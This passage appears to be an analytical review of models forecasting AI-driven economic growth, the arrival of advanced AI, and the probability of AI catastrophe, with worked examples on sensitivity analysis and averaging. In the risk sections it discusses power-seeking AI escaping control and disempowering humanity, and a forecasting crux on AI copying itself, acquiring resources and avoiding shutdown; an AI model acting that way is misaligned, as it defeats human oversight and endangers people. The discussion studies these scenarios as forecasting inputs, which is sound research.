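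The feedback is weaker still in the paper's own scenarios. Research spending is a share of GDP, so AI raises it only by making the economy larger, and ideas don't improve AI. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound. Any effect of AI systems improving their successors has to be included in the assumed gain per task.

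Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the feedback directly. Progress in one field of research can help another, as when better software helps design better chips, and higher output pays for more research. Each loop alone may be too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5 percent of work in other sectors leads to a singularity (growth so fast that output would become infinite at a definite date) within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

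The two papers share an author, Anton Korinek, and differ because one model leaves out a loop that the other was built to study, not because two groups of researchers disagree. The main values open to dispute are the strength of the loops and $\lambda$, which Korinek and colleagues set at 1. A data centre can run a million AI researchers at once, but many of them may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same experiment. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual test for software, which is whether algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. Software that passes this test could still take longer to accelerate because of parallelization constraints.

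Growth could also rise sharply without any contribution from research. Trammell and Korinek found in their review of the theory that automating all production raises growth dramatically, because machines can then build more machines without needing more human labour. Automating research would speed growth up further but may not be enough on its own to cause such a rise.

### Physical work and the last tasks

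Fully automated production requires machines that can do physical work, which the models treat very differently. Korinek and colleagues limit AI to cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers, and stop in 2030 largely because robots could matter after that. GATE puts physical and cognitive tasks on the same curve, so enough computing power eventually automates both. Someone who expects AI to master office work by 2030 but robots to take decades would have to change the structure of either model to represent that view.

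Jones and Tonetti show that growth can depend heavily on the few tasks machines can't do. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks, but people always have to do the other 5 percent, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building. By their formula, which does not count the benefit of moving workers to those tasks, output rises 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and 3.6-fold if it is 0.3. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining work. If machines can do that work too, growth can become explosive. Whether task complexity has a limit makes the same kind of difference in Korinek and Suh's model.

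Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which research and production both become more automated. In one version, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, and growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, where machines have improved and taken over tasks much faster. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, after the last weak links disappear.

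The elasticity of substitution between tasks does not seem to be the main difference between these models. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, Korinek and colleagues 0.5 and GATE about 0.61. All three treat tasks as complements, yet growth ranges from 2.5 percent in 2075 to 23 percent in 2027. Jones and Tonetti's two versions are even further apart, and they differ in how fast machines improve and take over the remaining tasks. A low elasticity makes those tasks important, but it doesn't determine when, or whether, machines can do them.

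The historical pattern behind the slower version is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, across American business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. This estimate depends on the share of tasks that were automated in each decade. To get those shares, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and judge when each was automated, a step they describe as "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1.

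## Which assumptions drive forecasts of when advanced AI arrives?

Results in the growth models depend heavily on how fast machines take over tasks, and most modellers choose that speed or derive it from an assumed curve. Timeline models are meant to forecast it by estimating when AI will be able to do some demanding kind of work, such as all the programming at an AI company.

### Forecasts from computing power

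The oldest timeline models forecast when computers will match the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. She then forecast when developers would have that much effective compute, which grows with spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Her median date was 2050.

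Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, an approach GATE later used too. Davidson's settings gave a date of 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. Updating only the inputs moves his model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, about ten years earlier.

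One exercise tested how much of a disagreement such inputs explain. In May 2023 Epoch AI released an interactive model called the Direct Approach, which resembles Cotra's but estimates the computation required for transformative AI from how AI performance improves with training. Transformative AI here means AI that makes world GDP grow by more than 15 percent in a year. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced three of the model's default inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

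| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5× | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Current spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
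| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Spending growth affected the date most, followed closely by algorithmic progress. The experts agreed with Epoch AI about current spending, so the 16-year gap between their median and the default comes entirely from the two growth rates.

Swapping inputs is weaker than a global analysis because, as in any one-at-a-time test, the effect of each swap depends on the starting point. Suppose that transformative AI needs a million times today's effective compute, and ignore improvements in hardware. Near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, spending multiplies effective compute by about 1.6 a year and algorithms by 2.7, so the wait is 9.4 years. With the superforecasters' middle values, about 1.1 and 1.4, it is 32 years. Replacing only the spending figure adds 3 years and replacing only the algorithmic figure adds 8, but replacing both adds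 23. Starting from the superforecasters' values instead, Epoch AI's spending figure takes off about 15 years. (In this sketch algorithmic progress matters more than spending, so Hadshar's ranking probably depends on parts of the model that the swap left alone.)

The inputs also don't match exactly. Epoch AI's ranges are 80 percent intervals, while the tournament's are 90 percent intervals. The tournament's question on algorithms was about image recognition, and it closed before Epoch AI published some of the research behind its defaults. Some of the gap may therefore reflect newer information that the forecasters might have accepted if they had seen it.

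The last row of the table shows that swapping in the superforecasters' values for the three inputs lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2070 from 76 to 53 percent. The superforecasters' own figure was below 4 percent, so the three inputs explain about a third of the 72-point gap. They explain less than a fifth of the gap for the experts. The rest comes from other inputs or from the model's structure. Many forecasters may have doubted that any amount of computing power would make the world economy grow by 15 percent a year, as most of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey did.

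### The AI Futures Model

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate what AI systems actually do instead of comparing them with brains. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the system completes half the time. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 starts from this measure and runs in three stages:

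1. Forecasts of computing power and staff at the leading company determine how fast effective compute grows. The model extends the time-horizon trend until it reaches the level that the forecaster thinks an "automated coder" needs. An automated coder could replace the company's whole programming staff. As AI does more of the coding, research speeds up and the date moves closer.
2. AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments, until it matches the best human researcher and can automate AI research completely.
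3. Automated research produces superintelligence within months, or slows down until more computing power becomes available.

The team runs the model many times, drawing each parameter at random from a probability distribution. It links some parameters, so simulations in which AI learns to code quickly also tend to have fast progress in research taste. Only some of the values are based on data, and the AI Futures Project calls the rest "intuitive guesses". When Eli Lifland, one of the developers, supplied the guesses, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030. His own median was mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

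The group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, had given much earlier dates. At median settings, the date for a slightly stronger milestone moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the team traced the five years to their sources:

- New parameter estimates: about 1 year
- Smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone: about 2 years
- Slower growth in computing power and staff: about 1 year
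- Counting the computing power that experiments need: about 1 year

About three of the five years come from changes in how the model works. The old version's developers had unknowingly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and varying the model's parameters could not have revealed this assumption.

Nobody appears to have published Sobol indices for the AI Futures Model. It has 33 parameters, so the two-table method with 4,096 rows would take 143,360 runs, which should be feasible for a model people can run on a website. The best available evidence comes from partial tests. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, METR, 2026) reports that changing one parameter can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

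Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to pin this parameter down, so he built a model with eight parameters that doesn't use them. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, $f$, follows an S-shaped curve:

$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v(\ln CS-\ln E)}}$$

Here $C$ is computing power, $S$ is software efficiency, $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ is how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows further. Kwa starts with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that pace held, going from automating half the tasks to automating 99 percent would take 2.7 years at the fast end of his range for $v$ and 7.5 years at the slow end.

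In the full model, the pace of progress changes because automation adds research effort while further improvements get harder to find. The median date for 99 percent automation is 2032. Kwa tested each parameter by fixing it at different values and drawing the others at random, which is much better than holding the others at their central values. Slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research delayed the date most. The relative importance of labour and computing power in research mattered little, because both grow quickly. Neither of the two influential parameters delays the median by more than a year or two unless it is near the end of its range that slows progress, and Kwa expects a date after 2036 only if both are.

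His ranges are educated guesses, and he spent about 15 hours on the project. The test also can't confirm or refute his complaint about the AI Futures Model, because his model leaves out the parameter he complained about.

### A dispute about the shape of a curve

That parameter was central to an earlier dispute. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*, which partly concerned how time horizons grow. Growth is exponential if every doubling takes equally long. *AI 2027* gave 45 percent weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less effective compute than the one before.

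It is easiest to see the difference in months. If the first doubling takes $\tau$ months and each later one takes $d$ times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

$$\tau+\tau d+\tau d^2+\dots=\frac{\tau}{1-d}.$$

When $\tau$ is 5 months and $d$ is 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, but when $d$ is 1 it never does. The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from one hour to each of two possible requirements for an automated coder.

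| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1,000 working years | 105 months | 45 months |

The choice of required horizon moves the date by 50 months on the exponential curve, but by only about 10 on the superexponential curve. A sensitivity analysis of the exponential model would give the required horizon a lot of weight. It would give the curve's shape no weight, however widely the analyst varied the doubling time, because the shape parameter $d$ doesn't appear in that model's equations.

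titotal argued that many different curves fit the few data points about equally well and lead to very different dates. The formula also has an odd consequence. Today's time horizon isn't in it, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether AI can now do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones.

The *AI 2027* forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the estimate of today's horizon should also increase the time allowed for the first doubling, because how hard a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. They gave two reasons to expect superexponential growth. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by METR's definition, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Second, long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a year-long project may need little more skill to manage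 a two-year one.

The first reason implies that the curve must bend eventually if such an AI is possible, but not necessarily soon. The forecasters conceded that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that point, though they thought this unlikely. After the exchange, they said they should have given the superexponential curve a probability above 45 percent.

They did accept some of titotal's other criticisms. A programming error in their model had made AI speed up research about threefold halfway to the milestone, when they had intended a little under twofold. Correcting this and other problems moved Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

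Their next model made the curve's shape an adjustable parameter, which let Kwa test it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, found that switching to an exponential curve pushed his forecast for an automated coder back five years, to 2034. However, a single value of $d$ still makes each doubling time shorter than the last by the same proportion. Lifland suspected that growth would speed up noticeably only once AI could do tasks lasting weeks or months, but the team found no equally simple curve that fitted this better.

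Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reexamined METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and questioned the time-horizon measure itself. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who saw horizons rise quickly between two and 30 minutes could mistake a quirk of the scale for accelerating progress. Outside that range, each doubling of human time adds a similar amount of difficulty, so the results give little support to a superexponential curve over the task lengths METR has tested.

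### What new measurements changed

The AI Futures forecasters started with a doubling time of 5.5 months for time horizons. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut this to between 4 and 4.5 months, partly as a result of which Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working year takes five years at 5.5 months per doubling and 3.3 years at 3.6 months.

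The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. It would be more serious if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, because that could bias the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

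Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's scale with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-based time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, they would lag the METR-based ones by about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the lag would be longer.

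By August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters had switched their preferred measure from time horizons to how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies, partly because people disagreed so much about the shape of the time-horizon curve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

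In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speed-up, the median date for fully automated AI research became February 2027. All of them now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

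This procedure shows how much one measurement can change a forecast. But it depends on simulations that had very low probability in the model, so it works well only if the model accurately describes how progress continues in those cases. The measurement is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

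Evidence about one part of the feedback loop can also leave other parts uncertain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that better AI adds far more research labour than he had thought. He changed his mind much less about whether extra labour can keep speeding up research when experiments also need computing power. He now expects automated research sooner, but has only moderately raised his estimate of a self-sustaining acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) adds that METR studied only AI research. Someone who thinks AI will struggle to get good data in other fields therefore has no reason to expect AI that beats experts at everything any sooner.

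New information has also changed the balance between the two inputs that mattered most in the Direct Approach exercise. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and public estimates have usually been too high.

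A model's capabilities depend on its effective compute, so if it used less computation than outsiders assumed, its algorithms must be better than they assumed. If outsiders think a system took $3\times10^{26}$ operations to train but it took $10^{26}$, its algorithms are three times as efficient as they thought. Forecasters who correct such errors will expect a slowdown in training spending to delay advanced AI less. Computing power still matters, because researchers need it to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

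### Errors that forecasters share

Better inputs can bring forecasts closer together without making them right. Averaged over a group of forecasters, the squared error is

$$\text{average squared error}=\text{variance of the forecasts}+(\text{average forecast}-\text{outcome})^2.$$

A decomposition of disagreement divides up only the variance among forecasts. It leaves out the error that the forecasters share, which nobody can calculate until the outcome is known.

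Forecasting errors have recently been large. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but still predicted that AI would solve only 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94 percent by September.

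Suppose three forecasters predict 20, 32 and 44 percent, and the actual figure turns out to be 94 percent. The variance of their forecasts is 96, but their average is 62 points too low, so their average squared error is $96+62^2=3{,}940$. A perfect analysis of why they disagreed would explain only the variance, which is 2.4 percent of that error.

Forecasters often share errors because they use the same evidence. Many recent forecasts rely on METR's time horizons, so if horizons on real work are as short as Naam reports, those forecasts could all be too early while agreeing closely. It can also be hard to tell who was wrong. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March the leading model was at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she judged her forecast much too conservative, although the 95 percent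 interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, which is close to her forecast, but they used new and harder tasks.

Forecasters also can't correct for past caution by moving every date earlier. In August 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in their scenario, which suggested that they had been too aggressive. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

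## Which assumptions drive estimates of catastrophic risk from AI?

Even if we knew exactly when advanced AI would arrive, we would still have to estimate how likely it is to end in disaster. A common approach is to break the question into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) used this approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

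Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science or military strategy. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The last column shows what the final estimate would be if that step were certain.

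| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Estimate if the step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
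| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The product is

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95=5.1\%.$$

Carlsmith's estimate would rise most if he became certain of one of the two steps he puts at 40 percent, and certainty about both would raise it to 32 percent. Doubt about a single step can lower the estimate by a much larger factor. A reader who accepts all his other numbers but sees only a 1 percent chance that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power gets 0.13 percent.

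Carlsmith is unsure of these numbers. When he tried low-end and high-end values for the steps, his overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. His note doesn't include new probabilities for the steps, so readers can't tell which assumption changed.

Carlsmith also warns that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can bias the estimate. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the product. They may also underestimate the later steps because they fail to imagine a world in which the earlier ones have happened. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that bypass one of the steps. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and got nearly the same answer. He admits this is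 weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

### What happens when the steps are uncertain?

In 2022, Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, studied the uncertainty more systematically in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, except that Bates assumed advanced AI would be invented and added a step for the probability that nobody deliberately orders an AI to do something catastrophic. The added step was meant to limit the result to AI that is out of control.

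Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7 percent for all respondents and 29.6 percent for the self-described experts. Bates attributes almost all of this difference to one step, whether a power-seeking AI could go on to disempower humanity. The experts put this at 75.9 percent on average, and all respondents put it at 57.0 percent. On a log scale, however, that step accounts for about 62 percent of the difference, and the chance that nobody deliberately misuses AI accounts for another 23 percent.

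Bates then borrowed a sampling method from a 2018 paper on alien civilisations by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. In each of 5,000 simulations, the model picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the answers together. One respondent may supply the probability that alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) is hard, and another the probability that AI disempowers humanity. Just over half of the simulated risks were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 was 50 percent or more.

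A smaller example shows why the results bunch near zero. Suppose there are four steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent, independently of the others. There are 16 equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 65.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |

The median risk is 0.81 percent, but the mean is 6.25 percent, almost eight times as high. Two thirds of that mean comes from the one combination in which every step has a 90 percent probability. A low probability at any step keeps the product low, however high the others are, because no probability is greater than 1.

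Bates's headline figure of about 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the odds of the simulated risks, not the risks' median or ordinary mean. To calculate it, one turns each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean was about 9.6 percent.

For someone who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is, the ordinary mean is the better answer. If a coin toss decides whether the true risk is 0.1 percent or 20 percent, the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, yet the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6 percent. (The geometric mean has done well in tests of how to combine different people's forecasts, but most of Bates's simulated risks are mixtures of answers that no respondent gave.)

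If the steps are independent, uncertainty about them doesn't lower the ordinary mean. In the four-step example, each step averages 50 percent, and $0.5^4$ is 6.25 percent, which is also the mean of the 16 combinations. The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore comes from the choice of averages. The 18.7 percent figure uses the geometric mean of the odds for each step, which gives a lot of weight to answers such as 99 percent. Using ordinary means for the steps would give a product close to 9.6 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the simulated odds at the end lowers the figure to 1.6 percent.

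Bates considers the 1.6 percent less important than the shape of the distribution, and recommends finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. To see which step would help most in finding this out, Bates compared the inputs of simulations with risks below 3 percent and above 35 percent. One version of the essay identifies the difficulty of alignment, and another the chance of containing an AI that seeks power. Neither version reports Sobol indices, which could have shown how close the two inputs are in importance.

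### Correlated steps and other structures

The main objection to Bates's sampling is that it treats a person's answers as unrelated. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may well also think a rogue AI would be hard to stop. In the four-step example, suppose the steps' probabilities are either all 90 percent or all 10 percent. Each step has the same range and average as before, but the mean risk rises from 6.25 to 32.8 percent.

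When a reader raised this problem, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together and compared the results:

| | Answers mixed across respondents | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Keeping the answers together nearly doubles the ordinary mean, though the comparison is rough because some respondents skipped questions. Bates accepted that correlation might have cut the headline figure substantially but thought this tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That is fair for the 1.6 percent figure, which would still be low. But the table shows that the choice of average matters more than the correlation, since it changes the estimate by a factor of six to eight.

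The structure of the risk model is uncertain too. In Carlsmith's chain, a catastrophe occurs only if every step goes wrong. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares instead treats catastrophe as the default, which humanity avoids only if several things go right. If safety required three independent successes, each with an 80 percent chance, the risk of catastrophe would be 49 percent, even though each success is likely.

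Bates's second study kept the survey answers but changed the model's structure. Carlsmith's chain of steps doesn't include when events happen, so Bates had each simulation assign a date to the AI catastrophe, to a complete solution to the alignment problem, and to other disasters such as nuclear war or permanent totalitarian rule. Whichever comes first determines the outcome. Bates fixed the probability of each step at its mean so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

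The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that used only these medians, the solution would always come too late, but about a fifth of respondents expected it to come before a catastrophe. The estimated risk was roughly half as high if AI was invented in 2070 instead of 2024.

Part of the fall to 6.7 percent is not reassuring, because in some simulations another disaster came first. In the race model, a single breakthrough also removes the risk completely, an assumption Bates concedes is probably wrong. Still, a plausible change to the equations lowered the estimated risk by about a third without changing anyone's views on the individual steps.

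### Bringing the two camps together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find out whether people would agree if they talked for long enough, which surveys can't show. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all experts referred by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

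The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than Carlsmith's and required human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

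The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among sceptics. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also gave similar forecasts for powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. Almost all of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after something like Carlsmith's first step.

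The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would take such a demonstration more seriously than a theoretical argument, and the concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 percent.

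Even that question is ambiguous, so two people who agree on the evidence could still disagree on the answer. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoiding shutdown" meant renting servers from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one group. These were mainly about alignment research for the concerned group, and about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI systems for the sceptics. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities are often debated, but they were weak cruxes for both groups. Each group did find it informative whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030.

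If ten unrelated questions each closed 5 percent of the remaining gap, about 60 percent of the original gap would be left. Real cruxes overlap, so ten of them would probably close less of it. The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask how the answers to different questions were correlated, but lists this as something it would like to study.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed less about the next thousand years. Over that period, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI (extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in people's wellbeing) was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The disagreement about risk by 2100 is therefore partly about the speed of change, though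 some of the closer agreement over a thousand years arises because that question covered a broader set of outcomes.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that differences in worldview explain much of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting. Better estimates for Carlsmith's six steps won't persuade a sceptic who objects to relying on such a chain at all.

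The conclusion about worldviews is plausible but hard to test with 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. Such a sample provides little evidence of how common either worldview is. The participants' attitudes to slow change could be a summary of their views on AI as much as a cause of them. Rosenberg and colleagues later published a journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

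### What kinds of claims divide people?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, took a different approach and analysed what people had already said in public. They collected 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026, and used language models to extract each guest's arguments about AI. Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including premises the speaker had left unstated, and sorted the premises into five types:

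- **Factual:** what is true now
- **Forecast:** what will be true
- **Causal:** what leads to what
- **Evaluative:** what is good or bad
- **Definitional:** what a word means

The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. They classified 7,526 pairs as contradictory and looked for the root disagreements in each, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

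Causal premises are common in these arguments, so one would expect them to cause many disagreements by chance. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the roots with its share of all the premises:

| Type of premise | Share of roots | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
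| Definitional | 4.1% | 5.5% |

Causal claims are the largest source of disagreement about catastrophic risk, but forecasts are the most overrepresented, accounting for 2.4 times as much disagreement as their share of the premises would suggest. Causal claims are also overrepresented, and both excesses are too large to be due to chance. Facts about the present account for only half as much disagreement as their share would suggest. In arguments about jobs, by contrast, forecasts made up 48 percent of the roots of disagreement.

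In a formal model, most causal claims would be part of the structure, and most forecasts would be parameters. If the podcast guests are typical, an analysis that varied only the parameters would miss the largest source of disagreement. But some causal claims can also be parameters. In Carlsmith's chain, for example, "A misaligned AI would escape human control" becomes a probability that an analyst can vary like any other.

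The percentages count disagreements but don't measure how much each one affects the risk estimates. Two speakers' disagreement might have four causal roots that hardly affect their estimates and one forecast that accounts for nearly all of the difference. Podcast guests are also not a random sample of experts, and this host tends to ask about science and technology, so values may come up less. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they were checking what the speakers had argued. It is harder to judge where two people who never met would disagree.

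Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration also found little sign of a moral conflict. The two studies used very different methods, which makes it more likely that people who disagree about extinction from AI mostly disagree about how the world works.

### Percentage points or log-odds?

Variance is a poor measure of disagreement when estimates of a probability span orders of magnitude. Suppose three forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 25 percent. Lowering the smallest estimate a hundredfold, to 0.001 percent, raises the variance by less than half a percent, while raising the largest from 25 to 30 percent increases it by 45 percent. As with the published growth forecasts, a variance decomposition would mostly explain the highest estimate and reveal almost nothing about why the other two differ by a factor of ten.

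Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, give low estimates more influence:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

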